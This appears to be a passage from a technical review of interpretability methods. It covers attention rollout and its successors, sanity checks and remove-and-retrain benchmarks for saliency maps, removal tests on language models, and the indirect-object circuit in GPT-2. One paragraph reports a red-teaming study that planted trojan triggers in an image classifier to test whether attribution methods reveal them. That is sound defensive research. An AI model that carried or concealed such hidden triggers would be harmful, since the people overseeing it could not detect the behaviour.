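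These comparisons between models don't directly test whether rollout describes the model it comes from, but they limit how well it could. If two models have nearly the same rollout scores, and one model's scores don't predict the other's removal effects, then the other model's own scores can't predict them very well either. For a pair with exactly the typical values, a model's own rollout could account for at most about 18% of the variance in its removal effects. Some of the mismatch may arise because removing a sentence can push the answer towards yes or towards no, while rollout scores are never negative. Rollout might therefore predict the size of the effects better than these numbers suggest, but it still wouldn't explain why a model answered yes.

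### The case for rollout in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token. Many of these models have a CLS token and no attention mask, much like the classifier that Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) argue in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* that an explanation method works better if it uses the quantities through which the model routes information. In such a transformer, those quantities are the attention matrices.

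In one study, researchers trained four image classifiers to recognise defect patterns on maps of semiconductor wafers. They used rollout for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 layers, and Grad-CAM for two convolutional networks and Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps its features on a spatial grid. To test each map, they blanked out pixels from the highest score to the lowest and averaged the probability of the predicted class as they went, so a low average means the map found pixels the model needed. The average was 0.21 for rollout and between 0.43 and 0.53 for Grad-CAM. Rollout's maps also followed the position of the defects to some extent, with a rank correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.04 and 0.02 for the maps of the two convolutional networks.

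As a control, Jia and colleagues ran RISE on all four classifiers. RISE covers random parts of the image many times and records how the prediction changes. Its results were about 0.1 for each classifier, which suggests that the gap came from the explanation methods and not from differences between the networks. RISE also beat rollout on the model that should suit rollout best.

Grad-CAM was a weak baseline here. On these small images, Swin-Tiny's last layer has a grid of only two by two cells, and the maps for the convolutional networks highlighted nearly the same corner of the wafer whatever the defect. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of blanking them out, the ranking of the classifiers reversed. They therefore claim only that their result holds for this combination of model, method and way of removing pixels, and that a method matched to a model is compatible with it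 but not necessarily the best one. That seems right. The experiment is evidence that rollout captures some real information about a small vision transformer, but it gives little reason to choose rollout when there is time to run a method that tests the model directly.

### Methods that put back what rollout omits

Several later methods each restore some of the missing steps. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) includes the value and output projections. A head adds $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ to position $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the vector at position $j$ after both projections. The norm-based score is the length of the added vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. In BERT, heads often put large weights on the token that separates sentences, but the vectors they take from it are short, so the token scores much lower by norm than by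 attention weight. Later versions also measure the residual connection, so they don't need to assume a factor of 0.5, and some multiply the resulting matrices through the layers as rollout does. However, a long vector may not affect the output, because another vector pointing in the opposite direction can cancel it, and this can't be detected from their lengths.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) brought in the predicted class. Their first method, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combines LRP with gradients of the attention weights. A simpler version from the same year, often called TransMM, computes the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to every attention weight, multiplies the two, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

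$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left( \nabla A_h \odot A_h \right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} R$$

Here $A_h$ is the attention matrix of head $h$, $\nabla A_h$ contains the gradients, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $R$ starts as the identity and is updated layer by layer. A head whose weights have no effect on the "singular" logit now contributes nothing to its map, and "plural" gets its own map. Setting negative products to zero still discards evidence against the class. In tests by Deiseroth and colleagues, the method of Chefer and colleagues almost matched AtMan on text, with a precision of 72.7%. On photographs it reached 58.3%, barely more than a uniform map would get.

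*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) extends TransMM with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into features that are each active on few inputs. For each patch, the method multiplies each feature's activation by the gradient of the class logit with respect to that feature, sums the products, and scales the attention to that patch up or down accordingly. On chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ordinary photographs, it improved on TransMM by 2% to 43% across all three faithfulness measures used, and most of the gains were statistically significant. Using only the feature activations or only the gradients was not enough.

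AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, covers more of the network than the other methods. It adds rules to LRP for the softmax step that produces the attention weights, for the multiplication of weights and values, and for normalisation. A single backward pass can then propagate relevance from a logit to the tokens through every part of the model, including the MLP blocks, and also score neurons inside the model. Like other versions of LRP, AttnLRP depends on choices about how to divide relevance, such as splitting it equally between an attention weight and the value it multiplies. The attention weights are now one of the quantities that relevance passes through, rather than the explanation itself.

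## Tests of whether attribution maps are faithful

There is no reference map for a trained network, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. Some researchers damage the network and check whether the map changes. Others delete the pixels that the map ranks highest and check whether the network's output changes. A third approach is to train a network on data designed so that researchers know in advance what a correct map must mark.

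### Randomising the network

A map that describes a network should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in stages, working down from the output, and recomputed the map after each stage. Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, took 17 stages. They also randomised single layers and left the others intact.

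In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network could only memorise the shuffled labels. It reached over 95% accuracy on its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If the map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

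Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps before and after randomisation with four measures:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation of absolute scores | The order of the pixels by size of score, ignoring signs |
| Rank correlation of signed scores | The order from the most negative score to the most positive |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Local patterns of brightness and contrast |
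| Correlation of histograms of gradients | The directions of edges in the two maps |

Plain gradient maps passed both tests by changing substantially, and Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing too. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. This is expected, since the method largely reconstructs the input. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed in the same way.

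After several steps of randomisation, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the maps from integrated gradients (IG) and gradient times input, and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high. But the rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

This happens because both methods multiply by the input. For example, if four pixels have values 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the trained network's gradients are 4, −1, 2 and 3, gradient times input gives scores of 0, 0, 1 and 3. If a random network's gradients for the same pixels are −2, 3, −1 and −2, the scores are 0, 0, −0.5 and −2. The signed order is reversed, but the order by absolute size is the same. An empty pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, and most pixels of a handwritten digit are empty, so a heat map of absolute scores shows the digit for almost any network.

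A user who keeps the signs would therefore see IG's maps change after randomisation. On Inception v3, its signed correlations were indistinguishable from those of the plain gradient. Whether Grad-CAM passes the test also depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its maps after randomisation were about as close to the originals in structural similarity as those of guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth patches, and two of them may score as similar on this measure even when they mark different places.

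Maps from random networks can look meaningful because of the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l} \, w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it is off. In an even patch of sky, the nine neighbouring ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At the edge of a wing, some are on and others off, and the gradient differs from its surroundings. The map therefore traces the outlines in the picture even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues found that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model at all, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps.

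Failing the tests is a good reason not to use a method for debugging, because debugging requires a map that depends on what the network learned. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a method is faithful, since a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass both.

### When two networks should get the same map

A method that fails the weight-randomization test may still be faithful. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A correct map for the trained network marks the digit, and an untrained network will probably also respond to the digit because the image contains nothing else. The two maps could then agree even though the method is accurate for both networks. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

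Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map should differ from what an untrained network responds to. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell the halved digits from the whole ones. In another, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labeled each pair by the photograph that belonged to a fixed group of five classes. A network fine-tuned on these pairs was about 77% accurate. Its guided backpropagation maps marked the espresso and left out the baboon, while the maps for a random network and for a network without the fine-tuning marked both. The plain gradient gave the same pattern.

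Their evidence is a set of example maps rather than similarity scores over many images, but it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on training. This is compatible with the earlier result that randomising only the upper layers of VGG-16 barely changed guided backpropagation's maps. Training on pairs can change the filters in the lower layers so that they respond less to the irrelevant photograph. Guided backpropagation could reflect that change without reflecting how the upper layers use the filters' output. Someone debugging a classifier would usually need to know about both the filters and how their output is used.

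Other researchers tried to repair the methods that failed. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) compute gradient times input for every class. A pixel keeps its positive score for a class such as "dog" only if no other class gives it a higher score. The resulting maps pass the sanity checks, but the method was designed to pass them, and passing was already weak evidence of faithfulness. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the requirement may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods.

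### Deleting the highest-ranked pixels

Removal tests check more directly whether a map identifies the pixels the network relies on. Researchers remove the pixels with the highest scores, usually by replacing them with a neutral colour, and measure how far the network's output or accuracy falls. They treat a steeper fall as evidence that the map is more faithful.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give a definition of faithfulness that separates two things such a test needs. The first is agreement, which means that the scores predict what an intervention on the model does:

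$$\left| \Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y \right| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the logit of output $y$, $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change implied by the scores, and $\xi$ is the tolerated error. If a map gives "key" a score of 2.0 and deleting the word lowers the logit by 1.8, the score and the drop agree within a tolerance of 0.3. The other condition, validity, is that training has prepared the model for the altered input. Otherwise, a large drop may only be the model's reaction to an input unlike any it has seen.

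Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and most of the original drop occurred because the first model had not been trained on such images.

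Removing features without retraining the model can make a bad ranking look good, as Hooker and colleagues showed with a small artificial dataset. Each example had 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which would normally suggest a good ranking. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained to be removed.

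### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues built a retraining benchmark called ROAR (remove and retrain). For each attribution method, they deleted the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels from every training and test image, trained a network from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy. They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet and on datasets of birds and food. They also ran a reversed version that kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest. The two versions produced 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each.

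Deleting the pixels ranked highest by the best-known methods (the plain gradient, IG and guided backpropagation) reduced accuracy less than deleting random pixels did, on all three datasets and at every fraction. The three methods also did no better than an edge detector. With 90% of the pixels deleted, accuracy differed by at most about five percentage points among them. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels chosen by IG or guided backpropagation were deleted. Deleting Grad-CAM's top pixels did lower accuracy.

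SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, was no better than random in ROAR and sometimes worse than a single map. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores from each copy before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the scores across copies, both did far better than random.

The basic methods may have done poorly partly because of how signs were handled when pixels were ranked. Squaring a single map, without any noise, raised it slightly above random. Squaring barely changes a ranking by absolute size, so the original ranking probably used signed values, which put strongly negative pixels last, as if they were the least important. Signs cannot explain the much larger gains from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues leave unexplained.

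Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but the retrained network is no longer the one that produced the maps. Suppose every photograph of a horse has the same watermark in two corners, and the original network uses only the left one. A perfect map marks the left watermark. After that watermark is removed, the new network learns to use the right one, and accuracy stays the same. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and this problem with redundant features, but argue that if accuracy does fall, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

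*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can also learn from the positions of the deleted pixels. If a map marks exactly the outline of a bird, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. The network could use that hole to recognize the bird, so a good map could score worse because it is precise.

### Blurring a map improves its score

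One group of researchers ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and suspected that Grad-CAM did well partly because its maps were smooth. When they blurred the maps from their own method, its results became similar to Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) examines why this is a problem for the benchmark.

Let $A$ be a map of the image $X$, and let $Z$ stand for the network and the attribution method that produced it. Blurring applies a fixed function $k$ to the map without consulting the network again. A basic result of information theory, the data processing inequality, then guarantees that

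$$I\big(Z;\, k(A) \mid X\big) \le I\big(Z;\, A \mid X\big)$$

where $I$ measures how much the map reveals about $Z$ for a given image. Blurring can therefore remove information about the network but cannot add any. If a blurred map still gets a better ROAR score, the improvement does not come from better information about the network.

Song and colleagues prove that a map can even score better after losing all of this information. In one example, each image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the left one. Depending on the network, a map ranks either the left or the right pixel first. ROAR deletes the pixel ranked first, so if the two cases are equally common, the pixel that determines the label remains in half of them. If both scores are replaced with their sum and a tiny amount is subtracted from the right pixel's score, the left pixel always ranks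 first, whatever the network, so the map gives no information about it. ROAR still gives this map the best possible score, because it now deletes the pixel that determines the label every time.

The shape of the deleted region has a large effect in practice too. Song and colleagues retrained networks on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, after deleting either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same total area:

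| Share of the image deleted | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither choice depends on any network. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but not a large hole. Blurring a map clumps its high scores together, so deleting the highest-scoring pixels leaves larger holes. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three deletion rates, Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads each local maximum over its neighbours improved it in 74. The improvements were often small, and the effect on Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, was inconclusive. ROAD, a later variant of ROAR that removes pixels differently, had the same bias.

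This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to delete whole objects, while the other methods deleted pixels scattered over the image. Deleting a whole object should lower accuracy if the map has found the right object, but some of the two methods' advantage could come from the shape of the deleted region alone. A fairer control for a clumped map would be a random region of similar shape, which is much harder to beat than scattered random pixels.

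### Comparing the top pixels with the bottom pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, use each map as its own control. They keep only the top $k$% of pixels in every image, train a network on the result, and do the same with the bottom $k$%. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference in accuracy:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

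A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative value means the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful for classification than those with the largest.

Shah and colleagues tested gradient maps, ranked by absolute size, on four image datasets. For simple fully connected networks, the values were positive on house numbers and mostly no better than random on clothing. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the values were negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so ignoring signs did not fix the gradient maps for these networks. For adversarially trained networks, the values were positive on every dataset and grew with the strength of the training.

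DiffROAR still measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, and clumping could affect the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels differently. To make clear which pixels matter, Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains the same square pattern in every image. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern almost never changed a prediction. But the gradient maps of ordinary networks marked both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks marked only the digit.

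Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map for one image marks places where the digit appears in other images. When they trained networks on a version with the digit always at the top, the maps marked only the digit. They also studied leakage in a simplified setting where each image is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the label, and all the others are 0. A network that adds up the first five numbers is always right, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions, whichever one holds the signal. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, they proved that the kind of classifier that training tends to produce has the same pattern, with equal gradients at the first five positions and none at the rest. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units also showed this pattern.

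The gradient correctly shows that this network is sensitive to all five numbers, but it can't show which of them produced this prediction. In the simplified setting, IG with a baseline of zero would identify the right number, because it gives no attribution to numbers that are already zero. IG loses that advantage on BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block contains a visible pattern. The main results of Shah and colleagues cover only the plain gradient, so they don't establish how far other methods share the problem.

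### Planting a feature and looking for it

A network trained on BlockMNIST can learn a sensible rule. Other researchers deliberately train a network to use a bad rule and check whether attribution maps reveal it, which is closer to how someone might use a map to find a fault.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) tested attribution methods using photographs whose backgrounds gave away the class. The methods could reveal that a network relied on the background, but they did not reliably identify training examples with wrong labels. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022) made the task more realistic by assuming that the user does not know what the misleading feature is. The methods then did poorly, especially when the feature was something like a blurred background, which has no obvious location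 for a map to mark. They also gave false alarms, suggesting that normal networks relied on the misleading feature.

These results are consistent with each other if maps are better for checking a suspicion than for forming one. A user who already suspects that the model relies on the background can check whether the scores fall there. Without a prior suspicion, the user sees a map that marks part of the background, part of the animal and some edges, and has to guess which of these matters.

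Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes the network give a chosen answer whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the image. They tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the trigger, an advantage that a real investigator would lack. The methods still often failed to identify the trigger.

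Researchers who know where the trigger is must still choose how to score a map. Suppose a patch covers 4% of an image, and the ideal map is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. A blank map has an average error of 0.04 per pixel. A map that is 1 on the patch and 0.1 elsewhere would lead a user straight to the patch, but its average error is higher, at 0.096. Comparing a map's average error with that of a blank map therefore penalizes faint background scores heavily. Comparing the average score inside the patch with the average outside would avoid this, but it would ignore whether the map had other bright spots that could distract the user.

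Experiments with planted features are also limited because the researcher knows that the network uses the planted feature, but not whether it also uses the object in the photograph. A map that marks both could be faithful. Trojans reduce this problem because the trigger overrides the network's normal answer. However, ordinary networks rarely depend so completely on one small feature, so a method that finds a trojan's trigger could still miss subtler faults.

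### Removal tests on language models

Removing words raises the same problem as removing pixels, because a sentence with gaps is unlike most training text. Tests for language models have tried to soften the removal. In a method called Soft-NS and Soft-NC, each token has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and the test keeps the token's embedding with probability $s_i$ and sets it to zero otherwise. It then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved. If $\Delta_0$ is the shift from zeroing every token and $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ the shift after this random selection, then

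$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}$$

This sufficiency score is high if the tokens with high attribution scores are enough to preserve the prediction. The comprehensiveness score, Soft-NC, reverses the selection so that these tokens are likely to be removed, and it is high if the prediction then changes a lot.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in these faithfulness measures. A method that assigns higher attribution scores overall keeps more words, so its sufficiency improves even if its ranking of the words is useless. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, random attribution scores kept 80 words on average and got a sufficiency of 0.132. IG kept 18 words and got 0.089, and the plain gradient kept 21 and got 0.087.

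Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.5. With $\alpha = 2.75$ they become about 0.75, 0.15 and 0.002, which average 0.3. The order stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected number of tokens. The test repeats this for targets from 5% to 95% and summarises the results as the area under the curve.

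They applied the corrected test to sentiment classification, yes-or-no questions and open-ended writing. The averages for the largest model they tested, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, were:

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Gradient times input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
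| Raw attention, last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |

On sufficiency, which tests whether the highest-ranked words alone preserve the prediction, every method beats random scores. On comprehensiveness, which tests whether deleting those words damages the prediction, the plain gradient barely beats random scores, and IG and gradient times input do worse than random. A text usually contains several cues for the same answer, so a map could find one and miss the rest. The advantage on sufficiency also depends on how many words the test keeps. On one set of short film reviews, the methods beat random scores on the 8-billion-parameter model mainly when the test kept more than half of the words.

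Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. Its lead on comprehensiveness is small, and they chose how many layers it uses separately for each dataset and model, based on how well it did on the same kind of scores. On one of the two smaller models, it leads on average only because of the yes-or-no questions, where all the scores are several times larger than elsewhere. Without those questions, it would be behind both raw attention and Value Zeroing, which zeroes one token at a time and measures the effect.

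The good result for raw attention also depends on the set-up. In the table above, the model recomputes its attention weights after the test zeroes some embeddings. Huang and Chan also ran a version on the smaller models with the attention weights fixed at their values for the original text, so that only the content of the tokens changes. In that version, several methods consistently beat raw attention.

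Huang and Chan also ran a conventional deletion test on the 8-billion-parameter model. They deleted 5% of the tokens at a time in order of their scores and recorded how often the predicted class changed. Averaged over three classification datasets, the plain gradient and IG did slightly better than random deletion, but on long film reviews they did slightly worse. When Huang and Chan instead added the tokens back in order, both methods did clearly better than random. The earlier finding that gradient methods can do worse than random rankings therefore also holds for language models from 2024, but only in some tests and on some datasets.

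The other experiments in this section, including the weight and label randomisation, ROAR, BlockMNIST and the trojans, used image classifiers, most of them from before 2020 or small by today's standards. Their numbers do not carry over to language models. For instance, a transformer has no convolutional filters that would make a random network's map look like an edge drawing, and text has no direct equivalent of an empty black pixel. ROAR would also take a lot of compute to repeat, because it requires training new models from scratch for every method and every deletion rate.

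Controlling how many tokens are kept makes comparisons fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that a text with zeroed embeddings is still an unfamiliar input. Madsen and colleagues address this by changing the model instead of the test. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling, is trained to restore masked tokens, so a text with a masked token is a normal input for it, and masking can meet the validity condition without retraining. This approach does not help with models trained only to predict the next token. Madsen and colleagues also have an interest in presenting it as necessary, because they work for Guide Labs, the company that built Steerling.

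Masked training also does not remove the need to test the agreement condition. Madsen and colleagues define a token's score as the change in the logit when a mask replaces that token, so the score matches the effect of masking that one token by definition. This does not guarantee that the scores predict the effect of masking several tokens together, and the result of Ancona and colleagues applies to that case. If either of two words is enough for an answer, masking only one changes nothing, so both score zero, but masking both can reverse the prediction.

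## Whether input attribution can reveal a mechanism

Even if a map passed every test in the previous section, so that its scores correctly described how the output depends on each part of the input, it could still fail to identify the mechanism, meaning which internal components compute what. For integrated gradients (IG), this follows from implementation invariance, the axiom that two networks with equal outputs for every input must get equal scores, even if they compute those outputs differently.

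### Two networks that compute a maximum

The larger of two numbers can be computed in at least two ways:

$$P(a, b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a), \qquad Q(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$$

Each formula describes a small network with one hidden unit. Network $P$ starts from $a$ and adds the amount by which $b$ exceeds it, if any. Network $Q$ starts from $b$ and adds the amount by which $a$ exceeds it. For the input (3, 1), they compare as follows:

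| | Network $P$ | Network $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the hidden unit | 0 | 2 |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| IG from a zero baseline | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Output without the hidden unit | 3 | 1 |

In $Q$, raising $b$ raises the output directly and lowers the hidden unit by the same amount, so the two effects cancel and the gradient for $b$ is zero. Because $a$ is larger than $b$ all along the straight path from the baseline, the gradient stays at (1, 0), and IG attributes 3 to $a$ and 0 to $b$ in both networks. The attributions are the same even though the hidden unit contributes nothing to the output of $P$ and two thirds of the output of $Q$.

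A researcher could compute IG for every possible input and still not tell the networks apart. At (1, 3), for example, both networks get (0, 3), although the hidden unit now matters in $P$ and not in $Q$. Completeness means that the full set of maps determines the network's function up to a constant, and implementation invariance means that the function determines the maps. All the maps together therefore contain no more information than a complete list of the network's outputs.

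The argument also covers the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, occlusion and SHAP, which depend only on a model's outputs or their derivatives. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) depend on how a network is built but don't necessarily reveal it. DeepLIFT and ε-LRP also give (3, 0) for both $P$ and $Q$. When such a method does give different maps for two equivalent networks, a viewer can tell that the networks differ internally but not how.

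The zero for $b$ could also mislead someone looking for a mechanism. It's correct, because a small change to $b$ has no effect on the output, but both networks use $b$. $P$ compares it with $a$ to decide whether to switch the hidden unit on, and $Q$ adds it and then subtracts it again. An input that the network uses can therefore still score zero if it makes no net difference to the output.

Running $P$ and $Q$ will never reveal the difference between them, but it matters to someone who wants to change the network, for example by pruning units that seem idle. A developer who tested $P$ only on inputs where $a$ is larger would conclude that its hidden unit is safe to delete, and the edited network would then fail whenever $b$ is larger.

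*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes the same distinction for explanations in general. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The formula for $P$ is a behaviourally faithful explanation of $Q$, since it gives the same output as $Q$ for every input. But at (3, 1) its intermediate value is 0 and $Q$'s is 2, so it isn't explanatorily faithful.

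This argument applies only to models that compute the same function. Barez and colleagues warn that two models can score equally well on a benchmark while one uses robust features and the other uses shortcuts. Such models usually give different outputs on some inputs outside the benchmark, so implementation invariance doesn't require their maps to agree. An input map might well expose the shortcut, for instance by highlighting a watermark, but it can't distinguish between different internal computations that produce the same function.

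### A sentence with two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a real language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They gave it incomplete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The model nearly always gave the right name a higher logit than the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

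A faithful input map for this difference in logits would probably give high scores to "Mary" and to the second "John". This would rule out, for example, that the prediction depends on the word "store" and not on who is giving the drink. But it wouldn't show how the model uses the repetition of "John" to predict "Mary".

Wang and his co-authors proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads to explain this. In simplified form, it works in three steps:

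1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before. Other heads detect the repetition by a longer route.
2. At the last word, "to", another group of heads reads this record and passes on a signal to avoid the repeated name.
3. The name mover heads, also at the last word, look back at the names in the sentence. The signal steers their attention away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

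They tested these steps by replacing the signal that one head sends to another with its value from a different sentence. The circuit also includes details that an input map can't show. The signal to avoid "John", for instance, contains both the name and its position in the sentence, and the position has the larger effect on the name movers. An input map gives the token "John" a single score, so it can't separate the two.

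"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the whole circuit by keeping its 26 heads and replacing the outputs of all other heads with their averages over similar sentences in which no name is repeated. The circuit preserved 87% of the difference in logits between the two names.

### Doubts about the circuit

Some of the doubts come from the original experiments. When Wang and his co-authors disabled the three main name movers, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because heads that normally contribute little compensated for the loss. Disabling a head can therefore badly understate its usual effect. The circuit also failed their strictest completeness test. Removing some sets of heads from the circuit had a very different effect from removing them from the full model, so other parts of the model must matter too. The account covers only attention heads, and the experiments left the MLP blocks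 running normally.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that scores such as the 87% depend heavily on how researchers remove the rest of the model. They can remove whole heads or only the connections between them, and they can replace what they remove with averages or with values from another sentence. These choices change what the circuit has to do, so a percentage means little unless researchers report them.

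In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which both names are repeated. Under the three-step account, the model should fail, because if it avoids repeated names it has none left to choose. It still did well, mostly using the same heads, and explaining why required an additional mechanism. Wang and his co-authors seem to have identified the relevant heads, but their description of the algorithm was too simple.

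A network may also have more than one valid circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively, and found several circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour. Input maps have a similar problem, because many lists of scores fit one prediction. Barez and colleagues accept that circuits may capture only part of a model's computation and can be hard to validate.

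All these doubts came from experiments on the model's internals. Those experiments could contradict the circuit because it makes claims about particular heads, but they would have had no bearing on an input map. Being testable in this way is an advantage of the circuit, although it doesn't make the circuit correct. Someone who only needs to know which words mattered is probably better off with a well-tested input map than with a circuit whose boundaries are disputed.

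### A name chosen to set the work apart

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distance his research on circuits from saliency maps. It first appeared in the Circuits essays, which he and others at OpenAI published from March 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote two social media posts from 2024 in which he explains the choice. In one, he recalls that many of his colleagues at Google Brain were deeply sceptical of saliency maps. In the other, he describes a walk with a senior colleague who had been put off by saliency maps and told him that all interpretability was "bullshit". He hoped that a new name would persuade such people to take a second look.

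In an earlier talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) tells what appears to be the same story, mentioning the colleague's verdict but not saliency maps. The link between the name and saliency maps therefore rests on what he remembered some years after choosing the name. The timing fits, since several papers criticising saliency maps had appeared by 2019. But a name chosen partly to win over sceptics shows what people thought of saliency maps and adds no evidence about whether those people were right.

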